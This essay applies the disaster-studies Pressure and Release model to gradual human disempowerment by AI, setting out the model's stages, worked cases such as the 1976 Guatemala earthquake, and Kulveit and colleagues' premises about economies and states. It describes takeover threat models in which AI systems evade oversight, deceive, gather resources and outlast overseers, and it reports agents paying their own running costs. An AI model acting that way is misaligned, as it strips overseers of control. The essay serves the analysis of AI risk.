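# Root causes and dynamic pressures behind the gradual loss of human control over AI

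## Disasters as products of society, and the slow loss of control over AI

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, with no sudden seizure of power by artificial intelligence (AI). People would still vote, run companies and sign laws, but these acts would count for less as AI systems did more of the work and decision-making behind them. Researchers in the older field of disaster studies look at how a society distributes power and resources to explain why an earthquake or a flood kills some people and spares others. One of their main tools, the Pressure and Release model, explains a disaster as a hazard meeting vulnerability that has built up over years from distant causes. A few writers have begun to look at AI in a partly similar way, but the terms used in the two fields need to be clarified before anyone can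 judge whether the model fits.

### Why researchers stopped calling disasters natural

Until the mid-1970s, many scholars treated disasters as accidents of nature. Some added that people misjudge natural hazards, and so rebuild on the same flood plain after every flood, and that economic modernisation would in time make everyone safer. As the anthropologist A. J. Faas recounts in *Disaster vulnerability in anthropological perspective* (2016), these accounts could not easily explain why disasters were far worse in poor countries than in rich ones, a difference that was becoming hard to attribute to bad luck.

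In 1976, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters" in *Nature*. They used worldwide figures on economic losses to attribute disasters to social and economic conditions, according to a 2016 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. About 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 7.9 occur every year, according to the same commentary. Only some earthquakes end in disaster, and Kelman and Golding, in *Unnatural hazards*, explain the difference by vulnerability.

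When an earthquake struck Guatemala in 1976, mortality was highest among slum dwellers in Guatemala City and Mayan Indians in impoverished towns and hamlets, according to *At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003), the book that sets out the Pressure and Release model. Middle-class families had better-protected homes on safer sites, and they recovered more easily. A journalist called the event a "class-quake". Wisner and colleagues trace the reasons the poor lived in flimsier houses on steeper slopes to a long history of political violence and injustice. They connect this history with Kenneth Hewitt's 1983 work and the argument that such histories "prefigure" a disaster well before it happens.

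Some disasters do have mainly natural causes. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from Lake Nyos in Cameroon and killed 1,700 people in their sleep, rich and poor alike. Wisner and colleagues accept that this disaster was mostly natural, but they think such cases are rare.

Heavy rain can wash away homes in Topanga Canyon, a wealthy part of greater Los Angeles, just as it can in the hillside slums of Rio de Janeiro or Caracas. But Wisner and colleagues point out that few victims of landslides in the world's cities are rich. They give no death counts for these slopes, so the comparison shows that the poor fare worse but not by how much.

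The *hazard* is the process or event that can cause harm, in this case the rain and landslides, which are much alike in both places. *Exposure* means the people, institutions and assets that a hazard can reach. An executive in Topanga Canyon and a street trader in Caracas are both exposed because their homes are on slopes that may give way, but they live there for different reasons. The executive likes the view, while the trader needs to live near work. If rents and land ownership leave only the hillside, people will settle there almost regardless of the danger.

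*Vulnerability* means the features of a group or institution that make it likely to suffer harm from a hazard and slow to recover. The trader may keep all their capital (home, clothing, tools) on the slope, with little cash in reserve and no lender willing to help. The executive can pay for engineering that makes a collapse less likely, and will probably have insurance, credit and a job to go back to after one. Vulnerability tends to go with poverty, but Wisner and colleagues warn against inferring one directly from the other. They call buildings unsafe and economies fragile, and reserve "vulnerable" for people. Any application to AI has to depart from this usage by also describing institutions such as ministries and courts as vulnerable.

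*Capacity* means the skills, resources and relationships people use to resist, cope with or recover from harm. Slum residents have it too, since they may know which gullies fill first or have neighbours who will take in a family. Wisner and colleagues admit that earlier research, including some of their own, focused so much on weakness that it risked making people look passive.

*Risk*, finally, is the potential for adverse consequences, and it depends on all of these together. Disaster researchers often write it as

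R = H × V,

where H is the hazard and V the vulnerability. The multiplication carries one idea, which is that if either factor were zero there would be no disaster. Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to risk scholarship for the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and for forecasters close to it, prefers a looser form, in which risk is some function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity and response, meaning what people do just before, during and after the event. Cooke warns readers against plugging numbers into it.

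Writers on AI use "risk" less strictly than disaster researchers do. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists several senses, including the cause of an unwanted event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. In disaster researchers' terms, a powerful AI model is a hazard, and the risk it brings also depends on who is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are.

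### Sudden and gradual loss of control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. This loss can be sudden or gradual. In a sudden loss, AI systems evade oversight, gather resources and seize power against the will of the people who built them. In a gradual loss, people hand over tasks and decisions one at a time, usually for good reasons. They keep their titles and votes, but their choices make less and less difference, even though no AI system has seized power.

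In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) broke both stories down into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and looked for a historical parallel to each. In the table, "superintelligent" means far more capable than any human.

| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI system with superintelligent capabilities | AI systems with general capabilities |
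| Event | The system creates biological weapons and builds drones | AI displaces human labour |
| Consequence | Human extinction | People lose autonomy |
| Number of agents | One | Many |
| Causal path | Linear | Non-linear, with feedback |
| Historical parallel | The 1973 coup in Chile | The 2010 Flash Crash |

The Flash Crash is an odd parallel for the gradual loss of control over AI because it happened so quickly. On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and the market briefly lost almost $1 trillion in value. Chin argues that traders had spent years handing the market over to algorithms before the crash. But the market recovered, and Chin concedes that nobody lost their autonomy.

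The comparison with disasters also shows a disagreement about what "gradual" means. In Chin's definition, small disruptions weaken a society until a critical event tips it into catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that needs no such event. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people's work and thought, so people could lose influence as that dependence ends. This difference matters for the Pressure and Release model, which was designed for disasters in which a hazard strikes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption.

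A gradual loss of control may be hard to recognise if formal arrangements stay the same. For example, a bank officer might sign off every loan that an AI system recommends. People still control lending if the officer can refuse and the bank could replace the system or do without it, but the signature alone doesn't show whether those conditions hold. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that delegation by itself does not amount to disempowerment. They describe further steps that lead to it: consequential authority passes to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. On their account, people could survive and even prosper materially in the end state, which is partly why it would be hard to notice.

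Governments and researchers have not agreed on whether a gradual loss of human control over AI should be called "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared definitions from laws, policy reports and research papers for Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The definitions differed on whether AI must first surpass human intelligence and whether the loss must be irreversible. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their own classification because they found it too uncertain.

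As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that they outperform experts with doctorates at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, and that they carry out cyberattacks with growing independence. It also reports that some agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps) earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. Businesses use AI in hiring, trading and logistics, and Stix and colleagues expect its role in defence and sensitive government work to grow. Use is very uneven, since an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

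Those 6.8 billion people may still be exposed, in the disaster researchers' sense. Someone who has never opened a chatbot can still apply for a job or a loan at a firm that uses a model to sort applications. A gradual loss of control requires only that AI be good and cheap enough for people to prefer it, while a sudden takeover requires systems that can deceive, persuade and outlast their overseers. The *Consensus* describes growing evidence of these abilities but judges them still insufficient for a loss of control.

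### How far researchers have joined the two ideas

Cooke, who argues for applying disaster studies to AI, thinks that effective altruists and the forecasters around them tend to treat catastrophes as acts of God, hazards that strike an undifferentiated humanity at random. O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner attacked a similar view in 1976. The charge is broad, and Cooke grants that an absence of careful reasoning is hard to cite. Still, much AI safety work does start from the hazard. Leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and Chin treats the capability as the hazard wherever possible, partly to match that practice.

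Gradual disempowerment does not fit that habit well, because its hazard is something people want. Chin writes that AI systems competent at many tasks are largely desirable, so most of the risk management has to happen downstream, in how society adopts them. Disaster researchers are familiar with this situation. To make a living, people settle on volcanic slopes for the fertile farmland and on flood plains for the cheap, flat ground.

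A sudden takeover looks more like Lake Nyos. If a hostile superintelligence could reach everybody, wealth and good institutions might protect people very little once it acted, and studying who was vulnerable would explain less. Cooke still finds the vocabulary useful in this case because such a system can't reach anybody today, so one can ask which steps would bring everyone within its reach and where somebody could have stopped.

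Several groups have used parts of this approach. Liu, Lauta and Maas brought vulnerability and exposure into the study of threats to humanity's survival. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential governing the drivers of global and existential catastrophes* (2023) named AI, along with climate change, as a process that could create or amplify other hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and fourteen sectors are to 24 risks from AI. The Pressure and Release model is meant to explain how such vulnerability arises, through root causes, dynamic pressures and unsafe conditions, whereas these ratings only identify where it is.

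Stix and colleagues come closer to the pattern of *At Risk*, in which a condition builds up under pressure and then meets a catalyst. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control once a malfunction sets it off. They expect economic and strategic incentives to push society into that state. However, they describe the vulnerability mainly in terms of what the AI system can do and access, and they had already set aside gradual disempowerment.

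Other researchers have approached AI from the study of industrial and technological accidents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares three technological disasters with the organisations that build AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a small example of the kind of link the Pressure and Release model is used to find, in which one design choice turned an existing inequality into a present harm. An American healthcare system used a model to identify high-risk patients for care, with past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill each patient was. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The patients were treated unfairly, but nobody had lost control of the model, so the case supports the method more than it supports the claim about disempowerment.

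No published paper appears to apply the whole Pressure and Release model to AI. Two web searches and two searches of a preprint archive found none. Cooke explains the model to readers who care about AI but does not apply it to AI, and adds that its makers built it for "natural" disasters, so its specifics sometimes need adapting. The causal links that the following sections draw between the distribution of power and a loss of control over AI therefore come from applying the model, and they still need testing. Where a researcher has argued for a link, the researcher or work is cited beside it. All other links are inferences from the model.

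## The Pressure and Release model, step by step

Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Ben Wisner published the Pressure and Release model in 1994, in the first edition of *At Risk*. They revised it for the second edition, published in November 2003, which many later writers date to 2004. The model usually takes the form of a diagram. On the left, root causes lead to dynamic pressures, which lead to unsafe conditions. The hazard comes in from the right, and the disaster happens where the two sides meet. *The dialectics of disaster* quotes the book's image for this, a nutcracker with people between its jaws.

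The model's arrows point towards the disaster, but an investigator follows them backwards. Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues describe a chain of causes leading from the disaster to increasingly distant factors, some of which seem at first barely related to it. They concentrated on poorer countries and chose not to engage with the large literature on technological risk.

### The three stages

*Root causes* are long-established and widespread economic, demographic and political processes that affect how a society distributes resources among its groups. This definition follows *Flood survivors’ perspectives on vulnerability reduction to floods in Mbire district, Zimbabwe* (Mucherera and Mavhura, 2020), which uses the model to study a farming district. It gives ideologies and limited access to power and resources as examples. *(Re-) conceptualising vulnerability as a part of risk in global health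 emergency*, which adapts the model to health emergencies, also lists features of the political and economic systems as root causes.

Root causes can lie far back in time. In 1521, after defeating the Aztecs, the Spanish decided to build what became Mexico City on the bed of a lake they had drained. *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, by Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, treats that decision as a root cause because it still influenced people's vulnerability hundreds of years later. Soft lake sediment amplifies earthquake shaking, and in 1985 an earthquake devastated parts of the city.

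*Dynamic pressures* are processes and activities that channel the effects of root causes into unsafe conditions at a particular time and place. Some are things a society lacks, such as institutions, markets or scientific knowledge. Others are large-scale forces, and Mucherera and Mavhura mention land-grabbing, deforestation and falling soil productivity. Wisner and colleagues picked out seven global processes for closer study:

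- population change
- urbanisation
- war
- global economic pressures, especially foreign debt
- the degradation of natural resources
- global environmental change
- adverse trends in farming

They warn that these processes influence one another in ways that make it hard to tell cause from consequence. Debt is a fairly clear example of a pressure. Wisner and colleagues observe that many poorer countries are too deeply in debt to afford reconstruction. People who still live among damaged buildings are then more vulnerable to the next hazard.

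*Unsafe conditions* are the specific form that a population's vulnerability takes at a particular time and place, in conjunction with a hazard. Examples include living on land that floods and having a fragile livelihood, one that fails to provide for basic needs such as food and shelter. A condition is unsafe only in relation to a particular hazard. A house on stilts, for example, protects a family from a flood but not from a drought.

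### Telling the stages apart

The same word can name a root cause in one disaster and a dynamic pressure in another. Wisner and colleagues distinguish the two by timing. Past wars and past urban growth can be root causes, since they may set up patterns that last for centuries, while recent or current wars and urban growth are dynamic pressures. An investigator therefore has to classify a process at a particular time and place, rather than a general category such as "war".

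Timing does not separate dynamic pressures from unsafe conditions, since both are current. The definitions suggest a fuller test, although the wording of these questions is an inference from them:

1. Can someone point to the factor today, in a particular place or group, and name the hazard that it makes more harmful? If so, it is an unsafe condition.
2. Is it a process, still under way, that keeps producing such conditions? If so, it is a dynamic pressure.
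3. If that process stopped, would the factor remain and probably give rise to another process like it? If so, it is a root cause.

Mbire, the district in the Zambezi Valley that Mucherera and Mavhura studied, shows how this works and where it gets difficult. Most of the district gets less than 450 mm of rain a year, so many farmers have settled on the flood plains for the water, damp soil and fertile silt. In 2015 floods directly affected about 498 households, made 109 homes uninhabitable and washed away about 80% of the crops. Mucherera and Mavhura gathered the views of 51 people through interviews, a group discussion and field observation, and found that the main drivers included shortage of land, farming on the flood plain, poverty and climate change.

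A homestead on the flood plain is clearly an unsafe condition. Zimbabwe has five main laws that control land use, some of which restrict building near rivers, but weak enforcement and reluctance to comply have limited their effect. The weak enforcement looks like a dynamic pressure, because it lets people keep building homes in dangerous places. The shortage of land is harder to classify. It would be a root cause if it came from how the country distributed land over generations, and a dynamic pressure if it came mainly from recent population growth. Deciding between them would require studying the district's history.

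Poverty is too general to put in any box of the diagram. Wisner and colleagues insist that a researcher must specify how a widespread condition such as poverty turns into a particular vulnerability, such as the likelihood of losing a home to a mudslide. Climate change is also hard to place, because it can make floods worse, which puts it on the hazard side, yet the book lists global environmental change among the dynamic pressures.

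A single process can also increase both the hazard and people's vulnerability to it. In 2001, heavy rain triggered a deadly mudslide in Algiers. The authorities had earlier cut and burned the forest on the mountain above the city and blocked the storm drains to deny hiding places to "terrorists". In the model's terms, the conflict was a dynamic pressure. Clearing the forest strengthened the hazard, and blocking the drains created an unsafe condition in the city.

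The same care is needed with AI. "Automation" could mean a decision a ministry took decades ago, a trend now under way across an industry, or an office that can no longer do its work by hand. By the test above, the first would be a root cause, the second a dynamic pressure, and the third an unsafe condition.

### Why the multiplication is notional

Wisner and colleagues call R = H × V a "pseudo-equation". It means that the risk of disaster depends on the hazard and on how many people, vulnerable to varying degrees, are in its way at the time. The formula therefore includes exposure, but not as a separate term. *Forensic investigations of disasters* gives the version that has dominated the field for some time, R = H × E × V, where E is exposure.

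The multiplication is notional because vulnerability has no agreed unit. Scientists can estimate how likely a given hazard is from long records of earthquakes or hurricanes, but no instrument measures vulnerability. Researchers have tried to quantify it, and Wisner and colleagues report a debate about whether this is possible.

An invented example shows what goes wrong if someone takes the formula literally. Suppose experts score two towns from 0 to 5 for hazard and vulnerability, then combine the scores in three ways.

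| | H | V | H × V | The smaller of H and V | H² × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Town B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

All three formulas give zero when either score is zero, and none gives a lower risk when a score goes up. Yet the first rates the towns as equally at risk, the second rates Town B as more at risk, and the third rates Town A as more at risk. The model gives no reason to prefer one formula over another. It supports only the properties they share, which are that a disaster needs both a hazard and vulnerability, and that more of either does not make people safer. The formula would be even less suitable for calculating risk from AI, because there is no long record of the hazard either.

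Wisner and colleagues say that a disaster occurs when a hazard hits a significant number of vulnerable people and damages their livelihoods so severely that they are unlikely to recover without outside help. By "recovery" they mean the physical and psychological recovery of the victims, and the replacement of their resources and of the social relations they need to use them. This definition depends on outside help being possible. A district can turn to the rest of its country, and a country to other countries, but if people everywhere lost influence to AI systems, there would be no unaffected people to help them.

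### What "release" means

The "release" in the model's name is the reduction of vulnerability, which relieves the pressure on people. Mucherera and Mavhura write that measures all along the chain can do this. But Wisner and colleagues argue that releasing the pressure means addressing the entire chain, back to the root causes, and that dealing with the trigger or the unsafe conditions alone will not be enough.

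The example of Mbire makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Farmers there build on stilts, keep a second home away from the flood plain and forecast floods from signs they have learned to read. These measures address unsafe conditions and probably save lives. But as long as the rest of the district is dry and people are short of land, families have a reason to keep farming beside the river. Mucherera and Mavhura therefore also recommend irrigation, better access to finance and ways of earning a living outside farming.

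According to Wisner and colleagues, governments often stop at the near end of the chain because technical measures against a hazard are politically easier than changing social and economic conditions. Changing those conditions usually means changing how power operates in a society, for example through land reform or the enforcement of building codes, and such policies often meet powerful opposition.

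### The Guatemala earthquake of 1976

The usual estimate of the Guatemala earthquake's death toll is about 23,000. Mortality was highest among slum dwellers and rural Mayans, which makes the earthquake a good worked example. The table shows the whole chain and which links come from *At Risk*.

| Stage | In Guatemala | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Root causes | A long history of political violence and injustice | Wisner and colleagues |
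| Dynamic pressures | The growth of the capital's slums; continuing political violence | Inferred from the book's list of global processes |
| Unsafe conditions | Flimsy houses on steep slopes | Wisner and colleagues |
| Hazard | The shaking of the ground | Wisner and colleagues |
| Disaster | About 23,000 deaths, with the highest mortality among the poor | Wisner and colleagues for who died |

Working backwards, we first ask why these people died when others nearby survived. Wisner and colleagues point to housing and location, and the unequal pattern of deaths is strong evidence that these mattered. If neither had, we would expect deaths to be spread more evenly, as at Lake Nyos.

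Urban growth may partly explain why poor people in the capital lived in such houses, on such slopes. People who come to a city for work and can't afford flat land will build on whatever is left. That doesn't explain the deaths in Mayan hamlets, where a different pressure must have contributed. An obvious candidate is adverse trends in farming, which are on the book's list.

Wisner and colleagues trace these pressures to Guatemala's history, which they use to explain why the poor had so little land, money and political protection. They cite Roger Plant, who in 1978 called the country a "permanent disaster". This historical link is the hardest to test. A survey of collapsed houses can show that weak walls killed people, but the claim that centuries of injustice led to those weak walls has to rest on historical argument.

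After the earthquake, the country went through years of civil war and genocide against the rural Mayan majority, which ended only in 1996. Soldiers herded hundreds of thousands of Mayans into new settlements, while others fled to remote forested mountains or to refugee camps in Mexico. These movements often forced already marginal people into dangerous places. The sequence of events shows that unsafe conditions can build up again soon after a disaster when the root causes remain, though it doesn't prove that the earthquake made the violence worse. Wisner and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who lack the means to protect themselves come out of one disaster more vulnerable to the next.

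### The Access model

The diagram of the Pressure and Release model has no arrow for that circle. It shows the situation when the hazard strikes, and it treats everybody in an unsafe condition more or less alike. *At Risk* therefore includes a second model, the Access model, which follows households over time and describes their access to the resources they need for a livelihood, before and after a hazard strikes.

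Wisner and colleagues define a livelihood as the command that a person, family or group has over income and over resources that it can use or exchange to meet its needs. Those resources include land and tools, but also information, cultural knowledge, social networks and legal rights. The model begins with ordinary life and goes roughly like this:

1. A household starts with certain resources. What it has, and what it can do with it, depends on class, gender, ethnicity and similar divisions. *The dialectics of disaster* quotes the book's phrase for the most fundamental factor, "relations of production and flows of surpluses", or in plainer words, who owns what and who keeps the proceeds.
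2. The household uses these resources to make a living, and it may manage to save something.
3. A hazard strikes at a particular time and place. It destroys some resources and may change the terms on which people can get others.
4. The household copes as best it can, perhaps by borrowing, selling possessions or turning to relatives.
5. It starts the next round with whatever it has left.

Suppose two street traders have neighbouring stalls on a flood plain, each worth 50, and a flood destroys both stalls. One trader has savings of 80, so she can replace her stall and still have 30. The other has savings of 20 and must either borrow 30 at a high interest rate or sell a sewing machine that brought in extra money. By the next flood, the second trader will probably own less and have even less to recover with. The Pressure and Release model would place both traders in the same category because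 they had the same kind of stall in the same location.

The Access model also explains choices that look irrational from outside. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, many working-class people refused to move to the outskirts. In the Pressure and Release model, their old neighbourhoods were an unsafe condition. But the neighbourhoods were also a resource for residents because they were close to work. Commuting from the outskirts would have taken a large share of their small incomes, so a policy that moved them out of danger could also have deprived them of their livelihoods.

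In this model, people are vulnerable because of their situation, and they can move into and out of it. Wisner and colleagues give the example of San Pedro, near Los Angeles, where one study found many young, low-income immigrant single mothers who did not speak English. They lived beside a harbour, in an area with a higher risk of cargo explosions, toxic smoke from refinery fires and severe earthquake shaking. Two miles away, other women lived in mansions overlooking the Pacific. Anyone using a checklist with a single box for "women" would have missed this difference. Several of the conditions that put the mothers at risk, such as their immigration status or the age of their children, could also change within a few years.

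The Access model is attractive for studying slow disasters. Droughts and famines caused 86.9% of the deaths that official data attribute to natural hazards between 1900 and 1999, while earthquakes and tsunamis caused 2.2%. A famine may have no single moment of impact, and households may sell their animals, then their tools, then their land. Gradual disempowerment, if it happens, would follow a similar pattern. People would lose income, skills and influence in stages, and each loss would leave them with less to bargain with at the next stage. This comparison is an inference from the model, but it suggests that the Access model may fit gradual disempowerment better than the nutcracker does.

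### Later work: FORIN, PEARL and a new book

The Pressure and Release model provides categories of causes for a researcher to fill in, but less guidance on how to collect the evidence. Forensic Investigations of Disasters (FORIN) is a method for collecting it, which Anthony Oliver-Smith, Irasema Alcántara-Ayala, Ian Burton and Allan Lavell set out in a 2016 guide for Integrated Research on Disaster Risk, an international research programme. "Forensic" here means searching systematically for the root causes and drivers of a disaster. Ordinary assessments usually describe current vulnerabilities and losses without explaining why they arose.

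The guide (IRDR, 2025) includes a descriptive stage in which investigators record the hazard, the exposure, the unsafe conditions and the resulting pattern of damage. Recording who suffered which losses establishes what the later causal argument has to explain, as the unequal death rates did in Guatemala. The guide also has sections on types of causes and on the social construction of risk, the idea that societies produce risk through their own decisions.

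FORIN researchers also rethought the hazard, which the original diagram shows as coming from outside society. *Forensic investigations of disasters* reports that researchers in Latin America have used the term "socio-natural" since the 1990s for hazards that people help to create, and that climate change has strengthened the case for the term. An AI system is an extreme case, since people create the entire hazard. Some companies and governments may therefore appear on both sides of the diagram, as producers of the hazard and as sources of vulnerability to it.

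The research project PEARL (Preparing for Extreme and Rare Events in Coastal Regions), which the European Commission funded from 2014 to 2018, examined what happens between a global pressure and a local danger. Fraser (2023) recounts in *Reflections from PEARL for an era of systemic risks* that researchers studied Genoa in Italy, Hamburg in Germany, Rethymno in Greece and St Maarten in the Caribbean. They paid particular attention to institutions, including informal practices.

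In Italy and Greece, the global economic crisis of 2008 left municipalities with less money for reducing disaster risk. It also worsened existing problems, since responsibilities were already fragmented and risk reduction was a low priority. But local institutions shaped the outcome in different ways. In Genoa, anti-corruption measures prevented the city from spending stimulus money on new flood defences. In Greece, clientelism (the exchange of political support for favours) hindered broader measures. The Italian case is especially useful because it shows that a pressure can act through an institution that is working as intended.

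The researchers compared how the Dutch and French Caribbean recovered from Hurricane Irma in 2017. The Dutch government kept tight control of recovery funds because the public in the Netherlands worried about misuse, while the French government promoted plans that took climate change into account. In both cases the results depended on local governments, which wanted to restore the economy quickly and protect their existing land-use plans. Fraser concludes that even small disasters can be traced partly to global pressures, but that those pressures don't fully determine them. Four coastal places with ties to Europe are a narrow basis for a general rule. Still, the finding is a reason not to attribute a failure in one ministry or company to a worldwide race to build AI without showing how the race affected decisions there.

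PEARL also examined how past decisions were leading to risks that had not yet produced a disaster. Anyone who applies the model to a loss of human control over AI is in the same position, because that disaster has not happened.

The most recent extension of the model is *Understanding and Addressing Disaster Risk*, a 2025 open-access book by Wisner, Alcántara-Ayala and colleagues. It argues that disasters result from chronic processes that create vulnerability and limit people's ability to respond, and that they are not events and do not happen quickly. This brings the theory closer to gradual disempowerment, which also lacks a clear event. But it also makes it harder to decide when a society has passed from being at risk of a disaster to being in one, because researchers can no longer use an event to mark the change.

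Wani's (2026) review of the book describes three additions to the original model. The "Triangle of Vulnerability" shows how political, economic and social structures together deny people access to resources. The "Circle of Abilities" covers what the older literature calls capacity. The term was changed in response to a complaint that international agencies treat capacity as a commodity they can deliver, when communities already have abilities. The "Progression of Safety" reverses the chain, going from action on root causes to safer livelihoods, although Wani finds it less clear than the model's explanation of vulnerability.

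The book also presents risk as often intentional, or at least as a foreseeable by-product of seeking profit, and uses the Brumadinho dam collapse in Brazil as one of its cases. On this account, an investigator should ask who gained from an unsafe condition as well as who failed to notice it.

### How often researchers cite the book

A review published in 2023 tried to measure the reach of the Pressure and Release model by counting works that cite *At Risk*. In August 2022, the reviewers found 5,423 in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, after removing duplicates. A search on Google Scholar, which also covers reports from governments and aid organisations, gave about 13,500. Researchers in each of 21 countries had published at least 150 of these works.

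The book's earliest citation dates from 1994, the year it came out, and concerns the vulnerability of refugees in Greece. Researchers have therefore applied its ideas beyond floods and earthquakes from the start. The later adaptation to health emergencies is a closer precedent for AI because it changed the model to suit its subject. It made heightened exposure an explicit part of the progression of vulnerability, whereas the original model had left exposure vague.

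These numbers show that the book is influential, but not that the model is correct, and they may not even measure how many people use the model. The search matched the book as a whole, which also contains the Access model and a widely used definition of vulnerability. An author might cite it to apply the chain, to criticise it or to support a single sentence in an introduction. The reviewers ran software over titles and abstracts to find common themes, but they did not set out to systematically review how researchers had used the framework. They found that references rose by 170% between 2011 and 2012. The model can't have become that much more convincing in a year, so some of the growth may reflect changes in publishing or in what the database covered.

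Even a count of real applications would not settle whether the model explains disasters, which critics dispute. A researcher who already knows a disaster happened can nearly always find something to put under each heading. Better evidence would come from using the model to identify dangerous places in advance, and then checking whether those places suffered more than others with a similar hazard.

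The reviewers make a modest claim for such frameworks, comparing them to the checklist a pilot goes through before take-off, or the one a doctor keeps in mind to avoid overlooking an unlikely diagnosis. They add that local people should test each item against their own experience. They also think such theories have affected what governments and aid agencies do, since "vulnerability" now appears in official guidelines and procedures. If the model is a checklist, its usefulness for AI depends on whether it leads investigators to causes they would miss by testing the AI system alone.

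## The argument that people could lose control gradually

The Pressure and Release model works backwards from a disaster, so anyone who applies it to AI first has to describe the disaster. Kulveit and colleagues described it in detail in January 2025, and *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. The idea has since reached a wider public. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (CBS News, October 2026), a researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

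Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome in which people are unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", though they might still live comfortably for a time. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a more extreme version, "absolute disempowerment", in which people have about as much say over their lives as cattle on an industrial farm. Because human flourishing takes up a substantial share of the world's resources, they think the process could even end in extinction.

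*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it values even without direct control over AI systems. For example, residents of a city might not know how an AI system runs their water supply but still get clean water on terms they chose. It would be a disaster if they lost the water, or lost any way to insist on it.

### The six premises

The argument runs roughly as follows, in a reconstruction that regroups the claims of Kulveit and colleagues:

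1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because they need people's work, consent and participation.
2. AI systems can replace much of what people contribute.
3. Companies, governments and other organisations have incentives to make that replacement.
4. Votes and consumer choice will not make up for the influence people lose.
5. A loss of influence in the economy, the state or culture makes losses in the other two more likely.
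6. Beyond some point, people may be unable to reverse the process.

If all six premises hold, people could lose their influence permanently. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power or deceives anyone, and the systems do exactly what organisations tell them to do.

Economies and governments have produced wars and pollution, but over the long run people have become richer and lived longer. Some of this improvement may come from laws, moral beliefs and sympathy, which could survive after an institution stopped needing people's work. The argument works only if "partly" in premise 1 means that a large part of the improvement came from institutions' dependence on that work.

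Premise 3 is easier to accept because the early steps look like success. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes how people might lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. A financial firm buys an AI system that trades better than people do, and its competitors have to follow. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them.

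AI could also make existing faults worse. Today, staff who get tired, object or leave hold back a media company that cares only about how long people watch. An AI system would pursue the same target without those limits.

### The economy

Most adults earn a living by working. Employers pay them because they need the work, and other companies compete for the money that workers spend. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, wages would fall, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people need. People would also lose their roles in economic decisions as companies handed planning as well as routine tasks to AI. Chin describes this process continuing until people cannot afford to survive.

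Economists have an established reply to premise 2. Automation can raise demand for the tasks people still do by making the economy more productive, and it can create new tasks, as the computer created jobs in IT support. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) accepts that this might prevent a lasting fall in demand for work, but adds that wages could still fall for a while because people need time to learn new skills. The reply also assumes that people will do the new tasks better or more cheaply than AI. That was true of IT support, but it would not hold if AI could learn each new task as soon as it appeared.

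A stronger objection comes from *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research). Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies, land and machines. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. If AI replaced every worker and output stayed the same, all 100 would go to owners, who are people. Humanity's share would not have fallen, although anyone who had lived on wages alone would have no income.

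The notes also discuss what would happen if AI systems earned their own wages. Competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since companies can build more computers quickly. If it did not, governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. They could also require everyone to invest this money and spend only the interest, so that people would have an income without needing new payments every year.

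This objection greatly weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor. It is less reassuring for people who own little, and *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* agrees that economic power would probably become highly concentrated. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, and on agents who act for the owner. If an AI system managed a fortune in ways its owner couldn't understand or correct, the owner would have a legal claim to it but little control over it. So the objection holds only if the state keeps protecting people and the AI systems serve their owners.

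### The state

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given citizens bargaining power. A government that could get its revenue and labour from AI would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in states that depend on oil revenue. They expect politicians to rely on AI to advise on which laws to pass, draft them and even interpret existing law. AI would also give states more influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. If citizens did revolt, an automated security force could stop them.

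Under premise 4, voting gives people much less influence if the winners cannot change what the government's systems do, or can break their promises without consequences.

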